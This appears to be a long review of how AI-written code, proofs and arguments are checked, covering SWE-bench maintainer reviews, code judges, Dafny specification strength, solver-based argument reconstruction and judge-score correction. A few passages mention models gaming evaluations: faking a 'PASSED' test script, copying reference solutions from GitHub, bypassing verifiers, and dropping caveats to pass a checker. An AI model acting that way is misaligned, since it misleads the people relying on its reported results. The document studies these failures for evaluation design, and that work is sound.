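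For five models from 2024 and 2025, the share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would accept was on average about 35 percentage points below the share with a patch that passed the tests. Some of this gap reflects the maintainers' high or changing standards, since they also rejected a third of the human patches. The researchers therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, the rate for human patches, so that a model that matched the human rate would score 100%. After this adjustment, the gap was 24 points, and about half of the patches that passed the tests still wouldn't have been merged.

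The maintainers rejected patches for several reasons, so the 24-point gap isn't a rate of false acceptance. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might catch these functional faults. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to maintainers but which SWE-bench isn't designed to measure. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches with functional faults that the tests missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

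The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally have. The study covers only 95 of the 500 tasks, and its newest model was more than a year old by the end of 2026.

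Telling a model about a project's expectations doesn't ensure that it meets them. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real code reviews, with separate tests for the repair and for the requirements. The models were given both the repair task and the requirements. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) violated the requirements.

It isn't clear whether newer models write better code in this broader sense. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families on tasks that both models had solved. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but automated scans for security and maintenance problems showed no consistent improvement in their patches. The maintainers did see an improvement between some Claude models. The two results needn't conflict, because the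 scans don't detect everything a maintainer objects to and the studies compared different models.

The maintainers seldom disagreed with the tests about patches that had failed. They looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found that 59.4% of its sample was flawed, but it had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, which made the sample more likely to include tasks with unfair tests. The maintainers saw a small, informal selection of failed patches from three projects, and many of those patches were probably just wrong.

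OpenAI's study counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while the maintainers' study counted correct patches that the tests had rejected. A flawed task with a wrong patch therefore counts only towards OpenAI's figure. With only 27 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the maintainers' figure runs up to about 19%, so it can't rule out a sizeable problem. As models write fewer wrong patches, flawed tests should account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

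### Judges that read code

Running tests requires a working copy of the project with all the software it depends on, which can be slow and expensive to set up. A judge can skip this by reading the code instead. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming competition problems. Judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which the other was wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Every judge that reasons at length before answering scored between 63% and 82%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. Every other judge scored below 60%.

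Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Code from stronger models was harder to judge. Averaged over 12 judges, accuracy was 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. That is a problem for grading a benchmark, where a judge usually has only one patch and must score it on its own.

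A judge does better when it can explore the whole project and has a reference. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), the judge had to decide whether a model's patch would get the same test results as the reference patch. It could search and read the project's files, including the tests, but couldn't run the project's code. It also had to fill in a template, stating what each patch changes, tracing what happens in each test and giving evidence for its conclusion.

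One pair of patches shows why the tracing helps. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django, and one called a function named `format`. A judge without the template assumed this was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, the judge looked up the name and found that Django defines its own `format` function in the same file. That function expects a date and crashes when given a number.

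On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78% to 89%, but the judge took almost three times as many steps. On 200 randomly chosen patches, half of them correct, accuracy was 93% with the template and 87% without it. Most of the remaining errors came from incomplete tracing, guesses about outside libraries, or real differences that the judge classed as unimportant.

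These figures measure agreement with the tests. If a patch is wrong in a way that the tests miss, a judge that accepts it is scored as correct. *CodeJudgeBench* has the same limitation, because its labels also come from tests. Judges like these can therefore save the work of running tests, but the results don't show whether they can find errors that tests miss.

Judges can also be too critical. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes judges that reject code that meets its requirements, then propose an unnecessary correction. The remedy is to run the original and corrected versions on the same tests, including extra tests that stay within the requirements. If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the correction wasn't needed and the rejection is overturned.

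### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, so that people spend their time on the cases that need it.

1. **Run the tests in a clean environment.** Before grading any model, confirm that the reference passes and that an empty patch fails. Then apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project. Dan and colleagues found that the original grader for SWE-Bench Pro ran in the same environment the model had used, so a model could have replaced Python with a script that prints "PASSED". Models also need to be cut off from the internet. One model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve, and only 237 of those results held up once GitHub was blocked.
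2. **Strengthen the tests.** Run all of the project's functional tests, then add new ones for cases they miss. Try the new tests on several correct solutions that differ from the reference, because a test that rejects one of them is too strict. Tests that the model could see or run while it was working are weaker evidence than tests it never had access to.
3. **Compare behaviour with the reference.** Treat each difference as a question for a reviewer. It counts as an error only if the input is legitimate and the requirements settle what should happen.
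4. **Review the patches.** Reviewers should record functional faults separately from complaints about style, and they need an "undecided" option for cases like the Matplotlib one. They should also read a sample of the patches that failed. An import error or a complaint about a missing name often means that the test expected something the task never mentioned.

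## Proving code against a specification

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas a test covers one input at a time. A wrong program can still have a valid proof if the specification requires too little.

### Specification, implementation and proof

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier.

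| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Specification | If n is at least 0 at the start, the result s equals n(n + 1)/2 at the end |
| Implementation | Set i and s to 0. While i is less than n, add 1 to i and then add i to s |
| Proof | Before and after every pass through the loop, i is between 0 and n, and s = i(i + 1)/2 |

The specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the result. The statement in the last row is a loop invariant, which the verifier uses as follows.

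1. Before the first pass, i and s are both 0, which fits the formula.
2. Each pass raises i by 1 and adds the new i to s. Since i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the formula still holds for the new i.
3. The loop stops when i reaches n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

Dafny passes such steps to an automatic solver and also checks that the loop ends. A program that Dafny accepts meets its specification for every n from 0 upwards. A rejection doesn't prove that the program is wrong, because Dafny would also reject this correct program if the invariant were missing.

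The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small checker rejects any invalid ones. Dafny relies on a much larger solver, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues note in *ALGOVERI* (2026) that researchers have found bugs in it. They consider Lean's small kernel more trustworthy, though proofs in Lean take more work.

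### What a sorting specification must require

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers into increasing order, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The table shows which outputs four possible specifications allow for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same distinct values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
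|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Allowed | – | – | – |
| [1, 2, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | – | – |
| [1, 3] | Allowed | – | Allowed | – |
| [1, 1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | – |
| [1, 3, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the last specification rules out every wrong answer. Even requiring both the same length and the same distinct values would allow [1, 1, 3].

For some of the hardest tasks in their AlgoVeri benchmark, Zhao and colleagues checked for this kind of gap by removing requirements one at a time and showing that each removal let in unintended behaviour. This shows that every requirement is needed, but not that the list is complete.

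### Certifying that a specification is weak or strong

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. A strong specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. They also define two degenerate cases. A vacuous specification has no valid inputs, so any program satisfies it. An infeasible specification has a valid input for which it allows no output, so no program can satisfy it.

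DafnyCert certifies that a specification is weak by supplying a second program and an input. In one example, the original program calculates how many extra rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The second program always returns 0, which also satisfies the specification. Anyone can confirm the weakness by having Dafny verify both programs and then running them on that input.

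DafnyCert finds the second program by changing the original and keeping the versions that still verify. It then runs them on up to 200 valid inputs to look for a different output, because many changes don't affect what a program returns.

To certify a specification's strength, DafnyCert generates a short test program that calls the original program twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called program's specification, not its code. The proof can therefore succeed only if the specification allows just one result for each input, though a failed attempt is inconclusive.

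A strong specification can still describe the wrong task. If the task had been to sort in decreasing order, the last specification in the table would allow exactly one output for each list, but that output would usually be wrong. A weak specification is also sometimes what the author wanted. For example, a specification for finding any shortest route between two towns should allow every shortest route.

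### How reliable existing labels are

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. It certified 91.3% of the specifications automatically. The researchers completed four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336 for about $0.27 each. The agent's certificates had to pass the same automatic checks as the rest, so nobody had to trust the agent.

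In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. VeriEquivBench includes many specifications that its creators had labelled weak from the start, so the 85% weak share doesn't measure how often models write weak specifications. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. Those labels came from the process in which a model wrote the specifications. The labels in Dafny-Synthesis, which people had assigned, were much more accurate. The published counts imply that about 185 of its specifications were labelled strong, of which 19 were weak.

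DafnyCert certified one Dafny-Synthesis specification as strong, although its human label was "weak". The specification allowed exactly one output for each input, so it was strong by DafnyCert's definition, but that output was not the one the task description called for. The human label was therefore right about the task.

An earlier tool, ProofPulse, classifies a specification as strong if the proof uses every line of the program. Of the 805 specifications it classified as strong, 393 were weak.

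Weak specifications also occur in carefully built systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

### Programs verified against almost nothing

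A program can pass a verifier without any postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a single "verified" score combines: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures the original request.

Researchers reproduced a 2025 system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

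| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the ordinary tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the programs that Dafny accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny checked basic properties, such as whether they finish, but not whether they return the right answer. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted about 3,600 programs that later failed the tests.

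The researchers attribute the missing postconditions mainly to the original system's prompt, whose example has none, though they didn't test other explanations. They also warn against reading too much into the 1.9%, because a postcondition written directly into the program can be meaningful without referring to the separate specification, and one that does refer to it can be trivial. The 94.7% is therefore more informative.

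Their own system, which produces Rust programs, rejects any component whose proof isn't tied to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them on another. Inadequate specifications, mistakes in the translation to Rust, and mistakes in the tests could all have contributed.

The team then checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs from the second benchmark that had passed the tests. One check turns each postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Another compares the precondition with the benchmark's own. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed all the checks, so many programs that worked had specifications that didn't fully match the task.

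### Reviewing specifications before using them

Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications, with a model writing the first drafts. A judge compared each specification with its original problem and flagged 14 (5.6%) as mismatched. One specification defined the answer as a list of chosen objects but allowed the same object to appear twice. The team corrected all 14. The judge may have missed others, so the true error rate could be higher.

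They also tried to satisfy the specifications with programs that return a constant or nothing. None of these programs verified in the 234 cases where the test applied. This check takes little effort and can catch many weak specifications. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, Silva and colleagues could expose 69% by replacing the whole program with one that returns default values. The other 31% needed subtler changes, such as swapping two elements of a list.

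Translating a specification from one formal language to another can also introduce faults. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust) for "vericoding", their term for having a model write verified code from a formal specification. They inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so about a quarter of the inspected successes solved a different task from the one intended. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because the sample gave small and large sources equal weight and included only tasks that a model had solved.

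Evaluators also need to check that a model hasn't changed the specification or made the verifier accept a claim without proof. All of these benchmarks screen for this with automatic checks, a judge, or both.

### The right output from the wrong program

Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a strong sorting specification, but bubble sort is far slower on long lists. Each of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks asks for a particular textbook algorithm. Gemini 3 Flash produced verified Dafny programs for 43 tasks (55.84%), but 31 (40.26%) remained after a judge removed programs that had bypassed the verifier or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. The simpler programs gave correct outputs, so whether they should count depends on the acceptance standard.

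Breen and colleagues translated 127 verified programs into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer. The translation into Python was part of the cause, but the specifications also set no limits on time or memory. Some of the verified programs that failed hidden tests in *Verified but Vacuous* may also have exceeded such limits.

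### What is practical now

In 2025, 82% of the vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of nine models. Most of those tasks were short, and success rates were much lower on AlgoVeri's harder algorithms in early 2026. Later that year, a much larger project showed that models can prove useful properties of widely used software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some of them before writing the proofs. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's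 *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody could read that much, so people have to rely on the proof checker and concentrate on what the proofs establish.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. The proofs concern 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proofs' main limits.

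| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The 239 test programs and the library code they run | Library functions that the test programs never use |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Whether the library's results are correct |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Environment | Single-threaded programs in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, multithreaded use, and any differences between the model and a real machine |

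Within these limits, the proofs rule out errors that random testing might never trigger. They are valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take over programs. The property is still weak in DafnyCert's sense, since an image library that always returned a blank picture could satisfy it.

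## Judging arguments in prose

Verifiers such as Dafny work because programs and specifications have exact meanings. Everyday, legal and scientific arguments are written in ordinary prose and leave much of the reasoning for the reader to fill in. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a model write out the premises of 3,175 arguments. More than half of the arguments came from other models, and some came from debating handbooks and newspaper columns. GPT-5.2 classified about 41% of these premises as unstated in the original text.

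Many good arguments also fall short of proof. Two witnesses who name the same suspect make guilt more likely but don't establish it, and an alibi could make it less likely again. Deductive logic can't model that change, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

People can reasonably disagree about such arguments, too. In *ReviewScore*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had groups of three graduate students score the accuracy of criticisms in reviews of AI conference papers. Even after the students rechecked disputed cases, agreement in the median group was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha.

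It helps to ask four questions separately. Does the extracted argument match what the writer argued? Does the conclusion follow from the premises? Are the premises true? Does the argument answer the objections to it? An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

### One argument, worked through

Suppose someone writes, "This mushroom is safe for people to eat, because deer eat it."

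1. **Extract the argument.** The premise is that deer eat this mushroom. The conclusion is that it is safe for people.
2. **Supply the missing premise.** The writer seems to assume that anything deer eat is safe for people.
3. **Translate into logic.** Let D(x) mean that deer eat x, S(x) that x is safe for people, and m this mushroom. The premises are D(m) and "for every x, if D(x) then S(x)". The conclusion is S(m).
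4. **Test with a solver.** The solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none, so the argument is valid. Without the added premise, it would immediately find one, in which deer eat the mushroom and it is poisonous to people.
5. **Judge the premises.** The first may well be true. The second is false, since reindeer eat fly agaric, which is poisonous to people. The argument is therefore valid but unsound.

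The solver can't check whether an argument answers objections. If a field guide lists the mushroom as poisonous, the writer needs to explain why the guide is wrong, but the formulas don't require that explanation.

The choice of missing premise matters a great deal.

| Premise added | Does "it is safe" follow? | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Whether deer eat this mushroom |
| Anything deer eat is safe for people | Yes | A general claim, which is false |
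| If deer eat this mushroom, it is safe for people | Yes | The original inference, now written as a premise |
| Most things deer eat are safe for people | No | How strongly the evidence supports the conclusion |

The third row shows how a charitable reconstruction can make any argument valid, however bad, by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The argument's weakness is then in that premise instead of the inference, and anyone who sees only the solver's verdict will miss it.

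### How ReviewScore reconstructs a criticism

ReviewScore uses a similar procedure to find "misinformed" points in peer reviews, which are criticisms that rest on a false premise and questions that the reviewed paper already answers. Students labeled 15.2% of criticisms and 26.4% of questions as misinformed.

For a criticism that gives reasons, a model first identifies the conclusion and the stated reasons. Using the paper, it then writes a full list of premises and translates everything into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some". The Z3 solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the system also rejects circular arguments. Next, a model translates the formulas back into prose and compares the result with the original criticism. If any of these checks fails, the system rewrites the argument, up to ten times. Finally, a judge scores each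 premise for truth from 1 to 5, and the criticism counts as misinformed if any premise scores below 3.

In a single attempt without feedback, 89.5% of reconstructions were valid, and people rated their faithfulness at 2.91 out of 5 on average. With feedback, all were valid and the average rating rose to 4.47.

One reviewer had suggested that a method of grouping examples that needs fewer resources "would be interesting" to try. The single attempt produced a valid argument that the authors *should* have tried it, a stronger criticism than the reviewer's. The version with feedback kept the criticism at its original strength. A solver alone wouldn't have caught the difference, because both versions were valid.

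In one of the more substantial human comparisons in this area, fifteen students spent 244 hours labelling 657 review points from 40 papers, including 1,748 separate premises. Ryu and colleagues compared eight models' judgments with these labels. The overall quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall in finding misinformed points, ranged from 0.38 to 0.48. These scores are too low to justify using the models to dismiss reviewers' criticisms automatically.

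Breaking criticisms into premises seemed to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was 0.14 when it scored each criticism as a whole and 0.47 when it scored the premises. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48. These scores aren't fully comparable because the human labels also changed from scores for whole criticisms to scores for premises, and F1 tends to rise when more items count as misinformed. The students also skipped the premises of any reconstruction they rated below 4 for faithfulness, so the results provide little evidence about badly extracted arguments.

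Small error rates on individual premises add up over an argument, as they do in long proofs. The labelled arguments had about four premises each, so a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of true premises could reject about 19% of arguments whose premises were all true.

### Arguments that lose their shape

Criticisms of scientific papers are often close to deductive. When Ryu and colleagues later applied the ReviewScore engine to a wider range of arguments, it turned 80.6% of the inductive ones, which generalise from evidence, into deductive ones. It also failed to properly reconstruct 81.6% of informal fallacies, such as "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious."

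Some arguments are invalid, and a faithful reconstruction should keep them invalid. Ryu and colleagues give the example of someone who reasons that snow always comes with cold weather, that it is cold, and that it must therefore be snowing. A system that can only output valid arguments has to change this one, perhaps by reversing the rule to say that it snows whenever it is cold, and the reconstruction then no longer contains the writer's mistake.

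Their newer engine, GAAR, looks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument, and it skips the validity test for formal fallacies like the one about snow. It also replaces the single faithfulness check with separate checks for accuracy, missing premises and unnecessary ones. A judge preferred the old engine's reconstructions to GAAR's in 21.4% of direct comparisons, excluding ties.

However, much of GAAR's advantage may come from better instructions. GPT-5.2, prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting, won 48.8% of its comparisons with GAAR on faithfulness, although only 80.8% of its reconstructions were valid. GAAR ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

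Little of the evidence here comes from humans. GPT-5.2 supplied the error rates for the old engine, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the comparisons. One expert reviewed 120 of those judgments and agreed with 89.2%. The expert also found 99.0% of 209 translations into logic correct, which is reassuring but covers only the step from written premises to formulas. Most of the problems arise earlier, when a model identifies the premises.

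### Checking each step for consistency

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the arguments in a model's own explanations one step at a time. The system translates each step into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step contradicts what the explanation has established so far. If it doesn't, Z3 tests whether the step already follows. If the step doesn't follow, a model looks for supporting premises in the source text or common sense, and Z3 tests the step again.

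In one example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the explanation | Premise that supports it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same facts | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Source document |
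| Charlie qualifies | None needed | Earlier steps |

A step can fail because it contradicts earlier ones, because it lacks support, or because the system can't translate it. The example also shows how easily a translation loses information. According to Feng and colleagues, the solver would report a contradiction if the second step were instead that Charlie is at most 15. But their formula for the common-sense premise sets only an upper limit. An age of 14 would satisfy both statements, so the false step would be unsupported rather than contradictory.

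The team tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and US tax law (SARA), using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Answers that were correct | Explanations that passed | Answers correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

A pass from VeriCoT was clearly informative on the puzzles, but it may have provided very little information on the biomedical and tax-law sets. Only about 86 biomedical and 56 tax-law explanations passed, so the 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy of the passing answers are wide enough to include the accuracy of all answers. VeriCoT also passed only about one in six of the correct tax-law answers.

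These figures measure whether the answers were right, which tests the reasoning indirectly. The premise scores are also indirect, because they come from a language model rather than from people. The model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the test.

VeriCoT can send the problems it finds back to the model, which then revises its explanation. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than 2 points on every test. Many revisions evidently made an explanation easier to verify without changing the answer. In a tax-law case, the original explanation included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT couldn't translate "might". The model dropped the remark, and the revised explanation passed. The remark wasn't needed in this case, but such a checker can reward a model for leaving out caveats.

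Another revision passed with its problem unfixed. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In the first explanation, large therapeutic molecules passed through them, which contradicted an earlier step limiting the pores to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons. The revised explanation relied on a type called Cx43. In the explanation's published formulas, Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels, large molecules can enter them, and large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. The formulas also keep the 1,000-dalton limit, so they are consistent only if large molecules don't exist. Since the formulas don't require any to exist, the solver finds no contradiction.

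### When the translator repairs the mistake

All these systems depend on the translator preserving bad reasoning as well as good. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) tests this on mathematical steps, where a prover can settle many cases. The researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as error-free and used GPT-5.2 to alter each one to make it invalid. Eight translators turned both versions of each step into Lean. If a prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had probably repaired the mistake, which the researchers call silent correction.

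In one altered step, x satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and a value that should be 45 is given as 51. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the hypotheses were contradictory and the false step could be proved. When Kimina translated the correct version, it declared x to be a real number.

All four models specially trained for translation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at preserving valid steps, had the highest rate on the three harder sets of problems. This is probably a side effect of training translators to produce statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired fewer mistakes.

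People in this study checked the altered steps but not the translations. On 219 sampled items, they agreed with GPT-5.2 95.9% of the time about whether the alteration had worked. The measured rates of silent correction could be too low, since the prover can miss a proof. How far the results carry over to prose is unknown, but silent correction seems likely to be more common there because prose leaves more room for a generous reading.

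### Translating back into prose

One possible remedy is to translate the formula back into prose and check the result. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also translate that prose into logic again and use a solver to test whether the new formula is equivalent to the original.

Agreement between the formulas can't rule out a silent repair. If the translator reverses the rule in the snow argument, the back-translation will read "If it is cold, then it is snowing", and the second formula will match the first. Finding the mistake requires comparing the new prose with the original, as ReviewScore's faithfulness judge does. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, because the error may be in a later translation.

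The team tested the method on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, the formulas initially matched for 45% of traffic rules and 62% of wildlife rules, and for about 85% of each after the system diagnosed and repaired mismatches. A separate language model compared the original rules with the back-translations. Across both models and both sets of rules, it found serious differences about twice as often when the formulas didn't match, but it also found them in roughly 16% of the rules whose formulas did match.

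One author checked the formulas for 25 rules without seeing the solver's verdicts. The formulas were faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed, and the others had only minor faults. A gap at least this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Back-translation gives a reader something useful to compare with the original, but these results don't justify accepting or rejecting a formula on the solver's verdict alone.

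### Ranking arguments in a debate

Debaters try to give better reasons than the other side and to answer its objections, and they rarely aim for deductive validity. An argumentation semantics is a rule for calculating how acceptable each argument is, given which arguments attack or support which others. The rule uses only the graph of these relations, not the wording of the arguments.

One such rule is QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Each argument starts with a weight, and its final strength depends on the strengths of its attackers and supporters. If it has attackers but no supporters, the calculation is:

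strength = starting weight × (1 − strength of attacker 1) × (1 − strength of attacker 2) × …

Suppose a juror argues that the murder weapon was a rare knife. A second juror replies that he bought an identical one nearby, and a third doubts the second juror's story. All three arguments start with a score of 0.5. Nobody attacks the third, so it stays at 0.5. The second falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the first ends at 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The doubt ranks highest even if it is baseless, because nobody has answered it. Used this way, QuAD measures which arguments have survived objections, not whether they are true.

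In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments with QuAD's on 19 online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order but not the graph. With a plain prompt, the average rank correlation for four models was 0.11 on both sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the prompt included three worked examples that traced the attacks and supports, the average rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play.

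The models seemed to rely partly on the order of the conversation. The team rearranged the arguments without changing the graph, so QuAD's ranking stayed the same. With the worked examples, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model judged badly. The prompt asked models to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports, so a model that marked down a baseless doubt would rank the arguments differently from QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues also didn't ask people to rank these debates, relying instead on earlier research suggesting that people's judgments fit the principles behind QuAD. The four main models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

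ReviewScore includes a small, more direct test of how seeing a reply affects a judge. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 authors' responses to their reviews raised its F1 on reasoned criticisms from 0.40 to 0.49. F1 did not change on questions and fell on claims made without reasons. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the responses gave the judge useful evidence about premises but also biased it towards the authors.

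### Solvers and rubrics

A solver gives an exact and repeatable answer about a formula, but for prose that answer may not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Every reconstruction in ReviewScore's final test was valid, including those of misinformed criticisms. The solver was useful because it forced the model to write down what the reviewer had assumed. A judge using a five-point scale then had to find the false premises.

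In rubric-based judging, the judge can give credit for evidence that makes a conclusion likely, require an answer to the main objection, and assess arguments that a solver-based system can't translate. But the verdict depends entirely on how the judge reads the text, and is open to all the biases that judges have elsewhere. Specific criteria probably help. The lawyers who graded Greek bar exam answers agreed more closely than the ReviewScore students did, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

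Solvers suit questions where a text states the conditions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but a reader still has to compare the formulas with the text. For a policy argument or an interpretation of scientific evidence, a rubric is the better main check, though a list of reconstructed premises can still help the judge. The list should mark which premises the system added. A reviewer with limited time should read those first, since a bad inference often ends up among them.

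## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge's score is the share of outputs it accepted, which usually differs from the share that were correct. In the earlier hypothetical test, experts found 80 of 100 outputs correct, but the judge accepted 86 because it let through 10 of the 20 wrong ones and rejected 4 of the correct ones. Anyone who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can calculate the 80 from the 86.

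### The correction formula

Let p be the true share of correct outputs, s the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts (its recall), and t the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The share it accepts overall, q, is made up of correct acceptances and false acceptances:

q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

The right-hand side equals p(s + t − 1) + (1 − t), so solving for p gives:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

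The judge in the earlier test had s = 0.95, t = 0.50 and q = 0.86, so the corrected score is 0.36/0.45 = 0.80, the same as the experts found. Rogan and Gladen worked out this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease because medical tests, like the judge, make errors.

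A raw score can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, which overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

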